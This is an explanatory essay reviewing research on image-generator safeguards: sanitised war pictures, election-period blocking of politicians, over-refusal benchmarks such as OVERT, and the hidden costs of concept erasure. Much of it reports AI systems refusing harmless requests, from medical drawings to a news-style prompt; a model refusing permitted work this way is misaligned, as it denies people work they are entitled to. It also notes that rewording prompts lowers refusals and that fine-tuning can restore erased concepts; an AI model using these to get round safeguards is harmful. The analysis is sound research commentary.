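In *Memory of the multitude and representation in AI-generated images of war*, Laba, Roman and Parmelee (2025) examined 200 generated pictures of the war in Ukraine. They wrote 23 prompts: seven neutral, seven from a Russian point of view, seven from a Ukrainian one, and two for things like a film poster. They gave these to Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion on a single day in August 2024. Two people had first tested the coding scheme on 35 pictures to check that they agreed on what the pictures showed.

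Stable Diffusion accepted every prompt and supplied 88 of the pictures. Midjourney supplied 72 and refused most requests involving the two presidents. Firefly supplied only 40 and refused all but one of the neutral prompts. Its pictures tended to place people in peaceful countryside. Soldiers appeared in 66% of the 156 pictures with people. Ruined buildings were common, but death, injury, refugees and suffering children were largely missing, and nearly all the destruction was in cities.

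Laba and colleagues call this a sanitised view of the war and warn that it could make viewers less willing to help victims. They studied the pictures and not the viewers, so the warning is a hypothesis. They also say they can't tell whether a service blocks content at the prompt, during generation or afterwards.

Refusals can't be the whole explanation, because Stable Diffusion refused nothing and still produced generic military scenes. The prompts quoted in the paper also ask for general scenes of the war, not for casualties, and the training data may have contained few pictures of casualties. Laba and colleagues cite one study in which wounded or dead people appeared in only 1–2% of pictures on Russian and Ukrainian news sites, though another found that 30–40% of pictures of 9/11 and the Afghan war in US and Saudi-owned newspapers were graphic. A model trained on news coverage with few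 graphic pictures would produce few of them even without safety measures. Some errors clearly come from the model. For example, the soldiers on Midjourney's imagined posters wore uniforms that looked like those of the 19th-century Russian Empire.

### Blocked politicians

Election pictures offer better evidence about outer safeguards, because researchers repeated the same requests for months. Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, started with 200 headlines about eight American politicians. A language model turned each headline into a description of a photograph, then wrote a slightly reworded version. The researchers sent all 400 prompts to OpenAI, Stability AI and StarryAI every week for 18 weeks, or 7,200 requests per service.

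On average, OpenAI blocked 17.0% of the requests, Stability AI 14.8% and StarryAI none. Stability AI blocked almost nothing until late October, when its rate jumped to about 64%, reaching 96% for people on the presidential tickets. The blocking ended two weeks after the election. A model would not lose the ability to depict a candidate and regain it four weeks later, so this was almost certainly an outer safeguard that the company switched on and off.

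OpenAI's safeguard was less visible because its system rewrote prompts before passing them to DALL·E 3. Only 1% of the rewritten prompts still contained a politician's name. A request for Tim Walz became a request for an unnamed white male politician. This prevents a deepfake, but someone who didn't know about the rewriting might conclude that the model couldn't draw Walz.

The blocks were also inconsistent. When OpenAI blocked one version of a prompt, it blocked the reworded version only 25% of the time. Across the services, only three prompts were refused in every week of testing. One came from a headline accusing Kamala Harris of having "staged a coup" against Joe Biden, which the language model had turned into a prompt for a photograph of Harris staging a coup. Blocking that picture is no loss to journalism, since it would have shown an event that never happened. Greene and colleagues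 measured how often services block political prompts, so their results don't show how often useful prompts are blocked.

### Should news use generated pictures at all?

Some people would say that none of these failures matters to news, because news organisations shouldn't use generated pictures at all. A photograph is evidence because light from the event reached the camera. A generated picture of a bombed street shows what such streets tend to look like in the training data. It looks like evidence about a particular street, but readers can't learn anything from it about that street that the reporter didn't already know.

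On this view, a convincing image of a wounded civilian who never existed would do more harm than a bland image of a soldier, because it would mislead readers more and could give people a reason to dismiss photographs of real victims. Labels help only while they stay attached to the picture. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Wise that people can't "unsee" images, and that fakes may become mixed into how people remember history.

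Safety filters do little about this problem because a misleading picture may contain nothing they are designed to detect. *False Claims, Credible Images* (2026) points out that most existing safety tests check for conventionally harmful content. It proposes a test for harmless-looking pictures that appear to be evidence for a false claim.

The argument is strong for pictures that readers would take as a record of an event, but weaker for cartoons, diagrams and openly symbolic pictures. The two kinds can be hard to separate, though. In 2024, a generated picture of tents arranged to spell "All Eyes on Rafah" became one of the most widely shared images of the war in Gaza. Many people understood it as a symbol, but critics objected that it gave a cleaned-up view of a war that journalists were risking their lives to photograph.

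Generated pictures are easier to justify in medicine than in history or news. A drawing of a heart is supposed to show hearts in general, so it can be correct without recording any particular one. A safeguard therefore removes something of clear value when it blocks a correct anatomical drawing, but may not when it blocks an invented photograph of a war.

### How often services refuse harmless requests

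In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) report the largest measurement of over-refusal. They used a language model to write 4,600 harmless prompts that sound risky, in nine categories, and tested five systems on 1,800 of them. They also wrote 1,785 harmful counterparts. The table gives the share of prompts each system refused.

| System | Harmless, all categories | Harmless, sexual content | Harmless, violence | Harmful, all categories |
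|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 68.0% | 32.5% | 48.6% |
| DALL·E 3, developer access | 18.5% | 34.0% | 15.0% | 57.2% |
| DALL·E 3, in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 36.5% | 34.0% | 76.3% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.0% | 86.5% | 54.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 7.5% | 1.5% | 3.0% |

Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon, often refused, so these rates come from unusually difficult cases and are not what an ordinary user would experience. The researchers also don't report results for medicine, history or news separately.

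The two rows for DALL·E 3 cover nominally the same underlying model, but it refused nearly three times as many harmless prompts in ChatGPT as through developer access. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI applied stricter rules to the general public. Whatever the reason, the difference is weak evidence of what the model had learned.

FLUX1.1 Pro, whose safeguard checks only the finished picture, refused 86.5% of the harmless prompts about violence and 97.0% of the harmful ones, so it barely distinguished between them. DALL·E 3 with developer access, which also checks the text, refused 15.0% of the harmless prompts and 53.5% of the harmful ones. Checking the text evidently helps to tell them apart, although DALL·E 3 let through more harmful prompts than FLUX1.1 Pro did.

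In general, systems that refused more harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to reword harmless prompts so that fewer would be refused. For sexual content, Imagen 3's refusals fell from 68.0% to 50.5%, but only 66.2% of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning. A prompt whose meaning has changed is no use to a doctor who needs an image of a particular body part in a particular position.

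Newer services still differ widely in how often they refuse requests. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of requests, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. Nano Banana 2's rate rose to 44.0% for prompts about race and 29.9% for those about religion. Some of the prompts repeat stereotypes, so not every refusal was a mistake. But Nano Banana 2 also refused some neutral prompts on all three attempts, including one about the social environment for women in Bangladesh that a news editor could easily have written.

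GPT Image 2 can still overreact, despite its low rate. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tested AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that the model refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital.

### The cost of removal is unmeasured

All the refusal rates above concern outer safeguards. *OVERT* excludes models edited to forget a concept. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of an erased or filtered model on medical, historical or news prompts, so what these fields lose through removal itself is unknown.

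The usual tests wouldn't reveal losses in these fields. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) lists how the developers of 12 safety methods checked for lost quality. Nine used COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and none used a medical, historical or news collection.

Yousaf and colleagues then tested several methods with TIFA, which uses questions about each picture to check whether it has the right objects, numbers, colours and positions. One method, DES, edits the text encoder so that unsafe prompts produce safe encodings. It slightly improved the model's FID, from 17.23 to 16.23, but lowered its TIFA score from 76.3 to 71.6. AdvUnlearn scored lower still, at 63.1. DES's largest loss was on food, where accuracy fell by 13.0%.

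DES was not meant to remove food, but the researchers found that it had pushed the encodings of different food prompts closer together, which probably made it harder for the model to tell similar requests apart. Medical drawings could have the same problem, because they depend on exact numbers and positions, such as which vessel leaves which chamber of the heart. Anatomy is also closer to nudity than food is, so an edit aimed at nudity might affect it more, but this is an untested guess. Yousaf and colleagues' own method scored 75.4, which suggests developers can avoid much of this loss, at least for the everyday subjects in TIFA.

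*Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) comes closest to a test of anatomy. It compares how much each edit reduces exposed breasts, genitals and buttocks with how much it reduces feet, armpits and bellies. A precise edit would affect mainly the first group. SalUn did worst, apparently because it had learned from unsafe pictures to associate the whole human body with nudity. A model edited with SalUn might struggle to draw a first-aid diagram of a bare chest. The test only counts visible body parts, so it can't show whether a doctor would accept the drawing.

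A direct test would give a model the same medical prompts before and after an edit and have specialists rate the images without knowing which version made them. The test would need to use subjects that the original model draws fairly well. If four fifths of its heart pictures are already wrong, the edit could look harmless only because there was little accuracy left to lose.

Filtering could do more damage than editing, because it can remove a whole subject from the training data. A model that has learned nothing about children can't illustrate a paediatrics course or a report on refugee families. A strict gore filter would probably remove photographs of surgery along with those of murder.

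### A separate version for professionals

One possible remedy is to keep strict limits for the public but give doctors, historians and journalists a less restricted version once they prove who they are.

Some of the technology for setting different limits for different users already exists. *InGuard* (2026) introduces a set of prompts with graded labels for pornography and gore, so that a safeguard can respond to the level of risk instead of only accepting or rejecting a prompt. A service could then allow a surgeon a higher level of gore than a schoolchild. Cheng and colleagues show that a test for over-refusal can also apply different rules to different groups. In their example, a provider lets one group use copyrighted works only if the author is dead.

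Such a scheme would help only with refusals. Verified cardiologists would still get inaccurate images of hearts, because safeguards don't cause those errors. If the developer filtered the training data, professionals would need a separately trained model. Concept erasure is more convenient, because the developer can serve the edited model to the public and keep the original for professionals. But the original then becomes worth stealing, and if someone leaks its parameters, the developer can't take them back.

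Verification also confirms only who users are, not what they will do. Suppose a service approves 50,000 professionals, and one in a thousand misuses the account or loses the password to someone who does. If each of those 50 accounts is used to make 100 harmful pictures before the company notices, the total is 5,000. A fake picture could even be more dangerous if it comes from a real journalist, because readers are more likely to believe it.

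Someone would also have to decide who counts as a professional. A government that issues press cards could deny them to its critics, and freelancers might have no employer to vouch for them. The woman whose request for a picture of a placenta was blocked by Midjourney might not have qualified either, since she was a clinical data analyst who wanted a present for a friend. Users would lose some privacy too, because the company could link requests about abortion or a war crime to a verified name.

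Specialised models avoid some of these problems. Wang and colleagues describe RoentGen, a model further trained on chest X-rays and their descriptions, and other systems that follow an outline of the organs they draw. These are more reliable within their narrow tasks, and a model that makes only chest X-rays is of little use for making pornography. But their accuracy may not carry over to textbook illustrations, and the specialised system in the corneal transplant study did badly. Hospitals that fine-tune an edited model for their own use would also have to check whether erased concepts have returned, since training on harmless pictures can restore them.
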